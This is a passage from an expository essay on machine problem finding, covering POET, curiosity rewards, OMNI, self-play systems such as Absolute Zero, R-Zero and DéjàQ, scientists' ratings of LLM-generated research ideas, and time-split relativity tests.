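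Both comparisons favour POET, because the researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. Woolley and Stanley's experiment with the skull had the same weakness. The step-by-step rival also received only as much computation as POET had spent on the target's direct ancestors, excluding its work on all the other courses.

The evidence for transferring walkers between courses is stronger, because it comes from running POET with and without that step. Without transfer, POET never produced and solved a course in the hardest group. In each of three long runs with transfer, POET tested about 19,000 times whether a walker from another course could beat a course's current walker, and in about half of the tests it did.

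One transfer shows how this helps. A walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle forward without standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump over them. POET then moved the standing walker back to the flat course. After 3,000 more rounds of training there, it scored 349, while the original shuffler scored 309 with the same amount of training. The stumps had taught the walker to stand, which training on flat ground had not, and standing turned out to be a better way to cross the flat course too.

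POET eventually runs out of new difficulties because its gaps and stumps have a maximum size and the walker's body never changes. Wang and colleagues suggested generating landscapes with networks like those that drew Picbreeder's pictures. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity and optimisation.

### Schmidhuber's curiosity reward

The idea of rewarding a machine for finding things it can learn is much older. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a curiosity reward, which a learner earns when its predictions about the world improve. A reward for surprise alone would keep the learner watching random noise. Under Schmidhuber's scheme, a learner that predicts a screen of static with 50% error, and still has 50% error after a day's study, gets no reward. If its error on an unfamiliar alphabet falls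 from 90% to 40%, it gets a reward, but the rewards stop once it has mastered the alphabet. In 2013 Schmidhuber described PowerPlay, a system that keeps looking for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve.

POET scores a walker on each new course and assumes that a middling score means there is something to learn. Measuring actual improvement would take more computation, because it would mean training a walker on every candidate course, up to 512 at a time. Most later systems also use current performance as a substitute for measured improvement.

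### OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

Even a perfect measure of learnability would not be enough for choosing tasks. An agent that has learned to collect three pieces of wood can learn to collect four, then five, then five while facing left. Each task is new and teaches the agent something, and there is no end to such tasks, so an algorithm that selects tasks only for learnability can spend all its time on them.

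*OMNI* (2023), by Lehman, Stanley, Jeff Clune and others, proposed asking a language model which tasks are interesting. People often write about what they find exciting or dull, so a model trained on their writing should have picked up some of their judgement. The system tells the model which tasks the agent can already do and asks which of the others would be interestingly different. The agent then trains mostly on tasks that are both learnable and interesting.

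The researchers tested this in simulated worlds, including Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Agents trained this way did better than agents that picked tasks at random or by learning progress alone. However, the researchers themselves had decided which tasks were interesting and which were padding. The result therefore shows that a language model can recognise padding, which is much easier than recognising an important question.

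OMNI picked from a fixed set of tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removed that limit by having a language model write each new task as code, including the simulated world and the rule for scoring the agent. A task might be to run an obstacle course quickly without touching anything red. The system then finds the most similar tasks in its archive and asks a model whether the new one is interestingly different, much as a researcher checks a new idea against the literature. In its demonstrations, the system kept generating varied tasks for simulated robots and adjusted their difficulty to what the robots had learned.

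The comparison with similar tasks probably matters, because an instruction like it may have restored variety in the Picbreeder replica. But a language model still judges what is interesting. If it treats interest and difficulty as nearly the same, as Mishra and colleagues' reasoning models did, it would add little to a rule that already selects for difficulty.

### Open-endedness for an observer

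In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to define exactly the goal all these systems share. They call a system open-ended for an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

In the definition, an observer tries to predict the system's future products from its past ones. The observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products is ℓ(t, T).

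- The system is novel if, for any t and T, some later product T′ has a larger expected error: ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- The system is learnable if seeing more products always reduces the expected error: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose a reader who has studied a research group's first ten papers predicts its 20th paper with an error of 3 and its 100th with an error of 8, so the group's work is moving away from what the reader knows. After the reader has studied 60 papers, the error on the 100th falls to 4, so the earlier papers help the reader predict the later ones. If both patterns continue, the group is open-ended for this reader.

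The definition excludes a television that shows static, because the viewer soon learns that every pixel is random, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. It also excludes a television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next. A program that prints endless cases of Goldbach's conjecture is excluded too, because a reader who has seen the pattern can predict the next case.

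The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them, an aerospace engineering student would find them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new. Even reading Wikipedia in a sensible order is open-ended for a person until they start forgetting earlier articles.

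One consequence is that a system can stop being open-ended for people while it is still making discoveries, because people can no longer follow them. Another is that open-endedness can be temporary. DeepMind's agent AdA, trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, kept surprising observers for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues expect POET's novelty to level off too, once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

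Hughes and colleagues also conclude that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned the whole collection would eventually find nothing new in its outputs. AlphaGo is open-ended for human players, who keep meeting moves they did not expect and can learn from. It cannot combine ideas from different fields, though, and Hughes and colleagues think people find its moves instructive largely because people invented Go.

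The definition is less helpful for judging whether a product is interesting. Hughes and colleagues leave that to the observer, who decides which features of a product matter by choosing how to measure the error. An observer who cares about every detail of ever more intricate theorems could therefore consider a machine open-ended even if other mathematicians would ignore it. Hughes and colleagues warn that, in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system may "rabbit-hole into the obscure theorems". Like the researchers behind OMNI, they hope that language models can steer such systems towards what people care about.

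### Language models that write their own problems

In ordinary RLVR, people supply the problems, but since 2025 several teams have had the model write them instead. *LongZero* (2026) traces how the idea has spread from code and mathematics to games and to agents that carry out tasks. Three systems show how the model is rewarded for writing problems.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and solves the problems. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver must predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program give a certain output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. When it has to write a program, it sees half of the examples, and the other half test its program.

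Python acts as the verifier. It runs each program to find the right answer, and it rejects programs that crash, use blocked packages, or give different results when run twice. The writer sees a few of its earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different. The team supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues trace the arrangement to Schmidhuber, who in the early 2000s had one agent invent questions for another to answer.

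*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The two take turns to train. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key, with no program to work out the right one. A question goes into the Solver's training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the key.

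*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) started with templates for school-level word problems and had the model rewrite them by moving a problem to a new setting, adding an irrelevant sentence, or changing the mathematics. One original problem asks how long a fog bank takes to cross a 72-mile-wide city if it covers 9 miles every 256 minutes, and the answer is 2,048 minutes. In one new version, scientists create the fog in an experiment, and the answer is the same. In another, the fog slows down steadily as it crosses, and the answer becomes 384.

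DéjàQ sorts its problems into eight settings, such as economic or scientific, and keeps the best in each, as a quality-diversity search does. A problem's score determines whether it survives and how much the model trains on it, but DéjàQ does not train the model to write better problems.

### What each reward pays for

All three systems score a problem by how often the current model solves it. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the formulas are:

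- Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
- R-Zero: 1 − 2 × |p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The system then subtracts a penalty for repetition.
- DéjàQ: p × (1 − p) × K/(K − 1), where K is the number of attempts. The last factor corrects for the small sample.

Suppose the model tries each problem eight times. (R-Zero uses ten attempts, but *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on it, uses eight.)

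| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty | DéjàQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a column. A problem that the model always solves scores zero in every system. R-Zero and DéjàQ favor problems that the model solves half the time, while Absolute Zero gives its highest reward to a problem solved once in eight attempts. Aiming for problems that the model very rarely solves is risky, because all eight attempts will usually fail. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, this happens 85% of the time, and the problem's writer gets no reward. On average, Absolute Zero's reward for a problem with success rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

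For answers that are either right or wrong, the p × (1 − p) in DéjàQ's formula is the square of the standard deviation that GRPO uses to compute advantages, so the score is zero in exactly the cases where GRPO learns nothing.

R-Zero's score measures how many of a model's answers match the most common one. At least one always does, so the score is never zero, even when every answer is wrong. If four of eight answers give the same wrong number and the other four are scattered, the question earns the full reward of 1, and the wrong number becomes the answer key.

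### Gains on outside tests

All three teams tested their models on problems that the models had not written. These are some of the average scores, in percentages:

| System | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Six mathematics tests | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Three coding tests | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mathematics tests | 42.6 | 49.9 |
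| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Three general reasoning tests | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| DéjàQ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Word problems with an added clause | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| DéjàQ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 68.0 | 69.6 |

Absolute Zero's result is the most striking because the model improved in mathematics by practising on Python programs. It averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human questions. In mathematics alone, it scored well below the best specialist, which reached 45.8 after training on 484,000 questions. DéjàQ's gain on MATH-500, the test least like its word problems, is well within the margin of error.

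Zhao and colleagues also tested how much training the writer contributed, which is more relevant to problem finding. When they trained only the solver and left the writer to follow its prompt, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. They concluded that training the writer helps but may not be the most important part. Showing the writer its earlier problems made a bigger difference, since the score without them was 43.8.

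Huang and colleagues found a larger effect in one model. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 in mathematics with an untrained Challenger and 49.9 with a trained one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference was only 1.6 points. The Challenger learned to write harder questions as the Solver improved. The first-round Solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. The third-round Solver got about half of the third round's questions right, which is the rate the reward is designed to produce.

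Self-written problems can also supplement human ones. Huang and colleagues trained models first with R-Zero and then on a collection of human problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 points higher than with the human problems alone, and the 8-billion-parameter model 3.7 points higher.

### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's gains did not last. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, then fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. One likely cause is errors in the answer key, which was the Solver's most common answer to each question. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check samples of the questions and found that the key was right for 79% of them in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. As the questions got harder, the training reinforced wrong answers more often.

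DéjàQ has a similar problem. Röpke and colleagues had a stronger model check the rewritten problems, and among those in which only the setting had changed, 22% were invalid before training and 36% afterwards. Before training, a high learnability score suggested that a problem was valid, because the model could rarely match a wrong answer key. After training, high-scoring problems were more likely to be invalid. The researchers suspect that the trained model could solve most valid problems easily, so many of those that still looked difficult were invalid. They recommend training the writer along with the solver so that the writer can keep up.

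Absolute Zero avoids wrong answer keys because Python computes the answers. A proof checker gives the same protection in mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues cite Minimo, an earlier system that trains a conjecture writer and a theorem prover together in a formal language. On tests like their training tasks, Absolute Zero's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving after 200 steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off.

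The other danger is that a Challenger can keep earning rewards by repeating one question of the right difficulty. R-Zero therefore groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards, so if 30 of 100 questions are near-copies, each of the 30 loses 0.3. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score was 3.3 points lower. DéjàQ rejects rewrites that stay too close to the original wording. Both methods compare words, so the fog problem can be rewritten as one about a spreading oil slick and count as new.

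That may be good for the solver. In DéjàQ, changing only the setting raised scores on word problems with an added clause by 6.7 points. OMNI would call many of these rewrites trivial variations. They are trivial as questions, but they still help the solver learn, much as a pupil learns long division by doing many similar sums.

### Difficulty and worth

These experiments partly support the claim that developers can turn problem finding into a rewarded task. The problem writer's reward is checkable, and training on it improved the solver's scores on outside tests. But the reward measures how useful a problem is as an exercise for one model at one moment, so a problem can earn full marks and be of no use to anyone else, or to the same model a week later.

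Even as a measure of learning, the reward is flawed. Zhao and colleagues define the ideal reward as the model's expected improvement from working on a problem, which is close to Schmidhuber's curiosity reward, but the one they use measures only difficulty. For example, a program might scramble a number through thousands of steps of arithmetic and return only whether the result is odd or even. It passes every check because it runs properly and gives the same answer every time. A model that cannot follow the arithmetic will guess and be right half the time, so the problem, like the noisy television, keeps earning a good score under all three formulas however often the model practises on it.

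Several recent papers try to fix the reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's score measures only how uncertain the solver is, and proposes a different one for training a model to use tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. Other papers extend self-play to tasks without a right answer. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the writer and the solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) uses no outside verifier. Better measures of learning would lead to better exercises, but they still wouldn't distinguish a deep problem from a dull one of the same difficulty.

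Supporters of self-play can reply that worthwhile problems may emerge at scale. The edge of a small model's ability lies in school mathematics, where people have already answered every question. If a model were as good as the best mathematicians, a problem it solved one time in eight would probably be an open problem, and a reward for difficulty would push the model writing the problems towards the frontier of mathematics without anyone asking it to. Wang and colleagues make a broader argument, pointing out that natural evolution, the only process that has produced human-level intelligence, generated its own problems as it went along. Zhao and colleagues' results offer some encouragement, since gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

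Those gains are in test scores, though, and show only that larger models benefit more from the exercises. An open problem can also be worthless. The conjecture about even numbers ending in 318 is probably at or beyond the limit of every mathematician's ability, and a model with superhuman skill could write millions like it, each slightly different in wording and structure. Evolution has a filter that these systems lack, because organisms have to survive among other organisms.

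POET comes closest to having such a filter. When the walker trained on stumps took over the flat course, it showed that training on stumps was useful beyond the course with stumps. None of the three rewards for language models includes a test like this. A developer could reward the writer according to how much practice on one problem improves the model's success on others, which would favour problems whose solutions contain generally useful ideas. This would take far more computation, because the model would have to train on a problem and then be retested on many others before each reward. The reward would also depend on which other problems the developer included, and people would have to choose those.

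## Scientists' ratings of ideas written by language models

Self-play systems reward difficult problems, using a model's success rate to estimate difficulty. No program can estimate in the same way whether an idea is worth months of work, so several teams have asked scientists to rate ideas. These ratings are the most direct comparison between models' ideas and people's, but a rating can change a great deal once somebody has tried the idea.

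### Ideas before and after somebody tried them

Before training a model to write research ideas with experimental results as the reward, Chenglei Si studied such ideas using human judges. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals by 49 researchers in natural language processing with proposals by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every proposal had to describe a new way of prompting language models, because such ideas take few resources to test. For each of seven topics, the agent looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by having the model compare them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the researchers' proposals from the agent's were right half the time, no better than guessing.

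The 79 reviewers did not know which proposals came from the agent. They gave its proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' proposals 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in all three of the team's tests. The agent's proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers' ideas were probably not their best. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea for the study. On average, the researchers spent five and a half hours on their idea and placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The agent had 4,000 ideas on each topic to choose from, but only about 200 of them were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for no repeats.

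The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged to the best or the worst quarter, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of finished papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reached 72% on the same measure.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry the ideas out. The team gave 43 researchers one idea each, chosen at random within a topic they preferred. There were 19 human ideas and 24 from the agent. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and they could change experimental details but not the method. Reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

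| | Researchers' ideas, as proposals | Researchers' ideas, as papers | Agent's ideas, as proposals | Agent's ideas, as papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly further than those for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The agent's ideas went from scoring higher to scoring lower, but with only 43 ideas, that reversal could be due to chance.

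Reviewers of a proposal tend to assume that it will work. One wrote of an agent's idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the paper is written, reviewers can see whether the idea worked. The agent had also proposed expensive studies with native speakers or other experts, which reviewers found exciting. In six projects, the researchers who carried out the work replaced these studies with automatic evaluation, but excluding those projects did not change the result.

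The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the method stayed the same. Reviewers most likely credited the written description with originality that they could no longer see in the working method. Scores before and after testing correlated only weakly, so even an expert's rating of an untested idea is a poor guide to how it will turn out. Both studies cover one narrow kind of research and a 2024 model that was not a reasoning model.

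### Taking a question from a paper without its answer

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, worked on a much larger scale and asked scientists to rate hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, about two thirds of them in biology and the rest in medicine, social science and chemistry. They avoided the main preprint server for computing and mathematics, because its papers are usually in models' training data and few of them test hypotheses. The procedure had five steps:

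1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini went through each paper and listed the hypotheses that its authors had explicitly put forward.
2. The same model received the paper's introduction and this list, and wrote a short factual background that ended in a question. Its instructions told it not to give away the authors' answer.
3. A filter looked for leaks. To set it up, the team had a model reword 1,000 hypotheses in 20 ways each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the rewordings were to the originals. A threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of them. If any sentence of a background or question was more similar than that to the authors' hypothesis, the team discarded the text.
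4. Each of 26 language models, seven of them reasoning models, received the background and the question and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.
5. The authors received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part. After removing incomplete and careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings. Nearly all the authors confirmed that the question and the hypotheses matched their paper. Two people checked 300 of the questions for hints about the direction of the authors' hypothesis. One judged 92% of them free of hints, and the other 82%. Most of the hints were in questions like "how can we enhance…?", which reveal the authors' goal but not how they meant to achieve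 it.

A question can reveal part of a hypothesis even when it leaves out the mechanism, as an example from the instructions to o3-mini shows. The hypothesis is that falling levels of androgens (male sex hormones) in old age release certain immune cells in the stomach from control and make disease more likely. The question that replaces it is "How do androgen levels influence the development of gastric diseases?" This hides the mechanism, but it gives the models the idea that sex hormones matter to stomach disease, which somebody first had to suspect. The study therefore tests whether models can answer a question with a good hypothesis, but it cannot show whether they would have thought of the question.

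### Hypotheses that expect no effect

Most hypotheses predict that one thing affects another, but some predict no effect, for example that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months will not change how they feel about the other party. Bao and colleagues call this a substantive null hypothesis, to distinguish it from the formal "no difference" hypothesis that statisticians set up in order to reject. Human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 91% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did.

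Such hypotheses are rare but can be very important. Special relativity, one of Wolf's examples, assumes that no experiment will ever detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The program that recognised null hypotheses made mistakes on about 0.5% of its test sentences, as large as the rates it was measuring. Its mistakes would affect people and models alike, so they probably don't explain the gap, but they make any ratio between the two unreliable. The authors also had an advantage, because they wrote their papers after doing the experiments, and some may have presented a disappointing result as something they had predicted. The models were asked for "publishable" and "novel" ideas, which may also have discouraged null hypotheses, because journals are known to be reluctant to publish findings of no effect.

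Bao and colleagues suggest that that reluctance may partly explain the models' behaviour, since published papers, and so the training data, mostly report effects. Another possible explanation is that companies train models to please their users. The team compared three small base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Two of the trained versions proposed far fewer null hypotheses than their base models (71% and 91% fewer), but the third proposed 3% more. These results are too inconsistent to attribute the behaviour to later training in general, and the comparison did not examine RLVR separately.

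Bao and colleagues also studied the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share that contained no statement of a null had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. This is consistent with scientists adopting the models' habits, but an abstract rarely shows whether a null was a hypothesis or a result, and much else in science changed in those years. AI editing is unlikely to be the cause, because the rate of null statements didn't change when a model polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

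### How varied the hypotheses were

To measure variety, the team subtracted the question's embedding from each hypothesis's embedding, reduced the resulting vectors to two or three dimensions, and measured their spread. The vectors for reasoning models' hypotheses were more spread out than those for other models, and about as spread out as those for human authors. The other models, even those from different companies, tended to give similar answers to the same question.

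This counts against the simple claim that reinforcement learning narrows a model's ideas, because reasoning models have had the most reinforcement learning. It also fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that, in Olmo 3, imitation removed far more diversity than the RLVR stage did.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Five of the seven reasoning models came from OpenAI, and two of the seven could search the web. Reasoning before answering may also produce more varied answers, even if the training itself made the model narrower. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would be better, since both were included and they share a base model, but the main results are averages over groups of models.

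The study also could not detect diversity collapse, the kind of narrowing that worries critics most, because each model answered each question only once. Collapse shows up when one model answers the same question many times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this when it wrote 4,000 ideas on a topic, and so did the model in Si's later experiment. A model could give varied answers across 100,000 different questions and still repeat itself on any one of them.

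### Which ideas scientists would pursue

Because each scientist rated five hypotheses, Bao and colleagues could compare ratings by the same person. When a scientist rated a hypothesis one point more probable, they rated their willingness to pursue it 0.31 points higher. An extra point for feasibility went with an increase of 0.13, and an extra point for novelty with an increase of 0.12. Probability therefore mattered about two and a half times as much as novelty. It mattered somewhat more in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments cost more there.

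Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The team estimates that if one hypothesis is 0.2 more similar to the scientist's own than another, on a scale where 1 means identical, the scientist would rate it about 0.6 points lower for novelty, 0.7 higher for probability and 0.5 higher for feasibility. The scientist would also be about 0.45 points more willing to pursue it, and more than half of that difference remains after accounting for the three ratings.

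This need not be vanity, because the scientists had usually just tested their own hypothesis, often with success, so a similar one is quite likely to be true. But it makes them poor judges of the originality that Wolf has in mind. They had invested the most in the existing answer, so a hypothesis that contradicted it would look improbable to them, and they would be reluctant to pursue it. Senior scientists were also slightly less willing than junior ones to pursue any of the models' hypotheses, though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

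The scientists knew that all five hypotheses came from AI, and they did not rate any written by people. Unlike Si's blind comparison, the survey therefore cannot show whether models' hypotheses are better or worse than scientists' own.

### How well LLM judges match experts

If LLM judges agreed with experts, developers could use them to evaluate ideas cheaply and to train models. Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, so they accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges rated almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. Telling the judges to use very low and very high ratings hardly changed this.

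The judges also favoured hypotheses written by models over the authors' when they rated both for 5,000 questions. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The feasibility and probability ratings were almost the same for both. The preference for models' hypotheses does not by itself prove that the judges were biased, because Si's human reviewers, who did not know who had written each proposal, also found the agent's more novel.

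Newer judges are better in some ways but still unreliable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from the GPT-5 and Claude families judge the novelty of ideas, using only clear cases from submissions to ICLR 2026. An idea counted as novel if most reviewers had praised its originality, none had disputed it, and the paper was among the best rated in its area. Ideas with the opposite record counted as less novel. When rating ideas one at a time, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.5 out of 100 on a measure that balances the two kinds of error.

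Small changes to the instructions could undo this. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs, and in some cases moved its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. The same change raised one judge's accuracy and lowered another's. More reasoning and access to related papers made little difference overall.

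*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) presents 1,381 research ideas with experts' verdicts. Language models' written reasons closely resembled the experts', but their novelty scores differed considerably, so a model's explanation doesn't guarantee that its verdict is sound. Reasoning models did better than others, which is mild evidence that training on checkable problems improves this kind of judgement, though reasoning models also differ from the rest in other ways.

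Bao and colleagues improved on the ready-made judges by training a reward model on the scientists' ratings. But such a model also learns the scientists' preference for familiar ideas.

### Rating questions instead of hypotheses

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) moved closer to problem finding by evaluating research questions. It started from 746 well-cited recent computer science papers. For each one, language models identified the earlier work that most influenced it and reconstructed the questions that the paper answered. Six models, including GPT-5.5, then received the earlier work and wrote five research questions of their own.

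For 50 cases, two experts and two LLM judges decided whether the authors' question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts did not know which question was which.

| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

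The experts said that many of the generated questions were framed as gaps in the literature but were narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had been given. Automated measures of similarity in wording and meaning did not confirm this, since the authors' own questions were closer to the earlier papers than the models' questions were. A narrow question may therefore differ from its sources in detail but add nothing important.

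The sample is small, and the two experts agreed in only 60% of cases. Still, both preferred the human questions, while Si's reviewers had found the agent's proposals more novel than the researchers'. The standard of comparison probably explains much of the difference. Most of Si's researchers had produced their idea in a few hours, while Sinhahajari and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's questions with ones that had led to published, well-cited papers. The same explanation fits a check by Sternlicht and colleagues, in which a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas, each with one from a highly rated paper and one from a model given only the research area. The professor preferred the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had judged wrongly.

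GPT-5.5 had more help than that model because it received the papers that had influenced the authors. Choosing what to read is part of finding a problem, and the authors had already done that part.

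## Time-split tests of research ideas

A time-split test gives a model only the knowledge available up to some date and compares its proposals with what people did afterwards, instead of having experts rate them. OpenFrontiers does something similar for solutions to known problems, but the tests below evaluate research ideas.

### The relativity test

Wolf sketched such a test in a postscript to his essay. He would take a recent discovery, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", and see whether a model that has never seen the discovery or the concepts behind it starts asking the right questions. He wanted to know whether a model can challenge its training data, generalise from tiny hints and ask non-obvious questions that open new lines of research. The main difficulty, he noted, is that developers train most models on nearly everything people have written.

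Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a historical version of the time-split test in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence. In another version, the training knowledge would stop at 1901 and the system would have to derive special relativity.

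The cutoff date strongly affects what a time-split test measures. By 1911 Einstein had already proposed that nobody in a closed box can tell gravity from acceleration, and had worked out that gravity should therefore bend light. A model given everything published up to then would start with Einstein's question and his best clue. Getting from there to general relativity took him four more years and a kind of geometry that his friend Grossmann had to show him. A model that did the same would achieve something extraordinary, but it would mostly be solving a problem he had already posed.

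The 1901 version comes closer to problem finding. Most physicists of the day blamed their failure to detect the ether on their theories of it, not on the idea of time. *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, predicts that a model would fail this version because old texts treat absolute time as given, so the model would keep proposing better ethers. Even if it listed "there is no ether" among dozens of options, it would have no good reason to choose it.

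This prediction is untested, and the old texts were less uniform than it assumes. In 1898 the mathematician Henri Poincaré published an essay arguing that people have no direct intuition of whether two distant events happen at the same time. A model would still have had to notice that this essay on the philosophy of measurement was relevant to a puzzle about light.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, goes further and argues that language models cannot pass such a test at all. Einstein, in a letter to a friend, described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction of their consequences. Zahavy calls the jump abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that explains something puzzling. A modern model could plausibly do the deduction given Einstein's premises, but Zahavy thinks it is structurally incapable of the jump. Nobody can deduce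 premises, and there was too little data in Einstein's day to reach them by induction, which infers a rule from many cases.

I find the distinction more convincing than the impossibility claim. A chatbot that suggests a burst pipe to explain a wet ceiling is already doing abduction, so Zahavy's claim has to be about explanations that need new concepts. A single case study from physics can't show that no language model will ever produce such an explanation. The distinction does help with designing the test, because a prompt that supplies the premises would leave the model only the deduction.

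### Models trained only on old text

Several teams built such models in 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), drawing on a report in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of physical effects already observable at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, imitating the phrases of old physics without grasping how the effects were related.

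The prompts also revealed a lot about the answers. In 1900 the photoelectric effect was one of many oddities, and Hla chose it because of what came later. Hla gave the model Einstein's own thought experiment about a person in a lift, which was the starting point of general relativity. Spotting the one good remark among the bad ones also required knowing the answer.

The largest of these models is probably talkie, built by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its cut-off is too late for the relativity test, but Levine and colleagues hoped to see whether it could predict later science. According to 张, it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and digitising them introduces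 errors and mixes texts together. For example, a 1905 textbook scanned from a 1960 reprint might include a modern preface. A few sentences about Einstein could spoil the relativity test.

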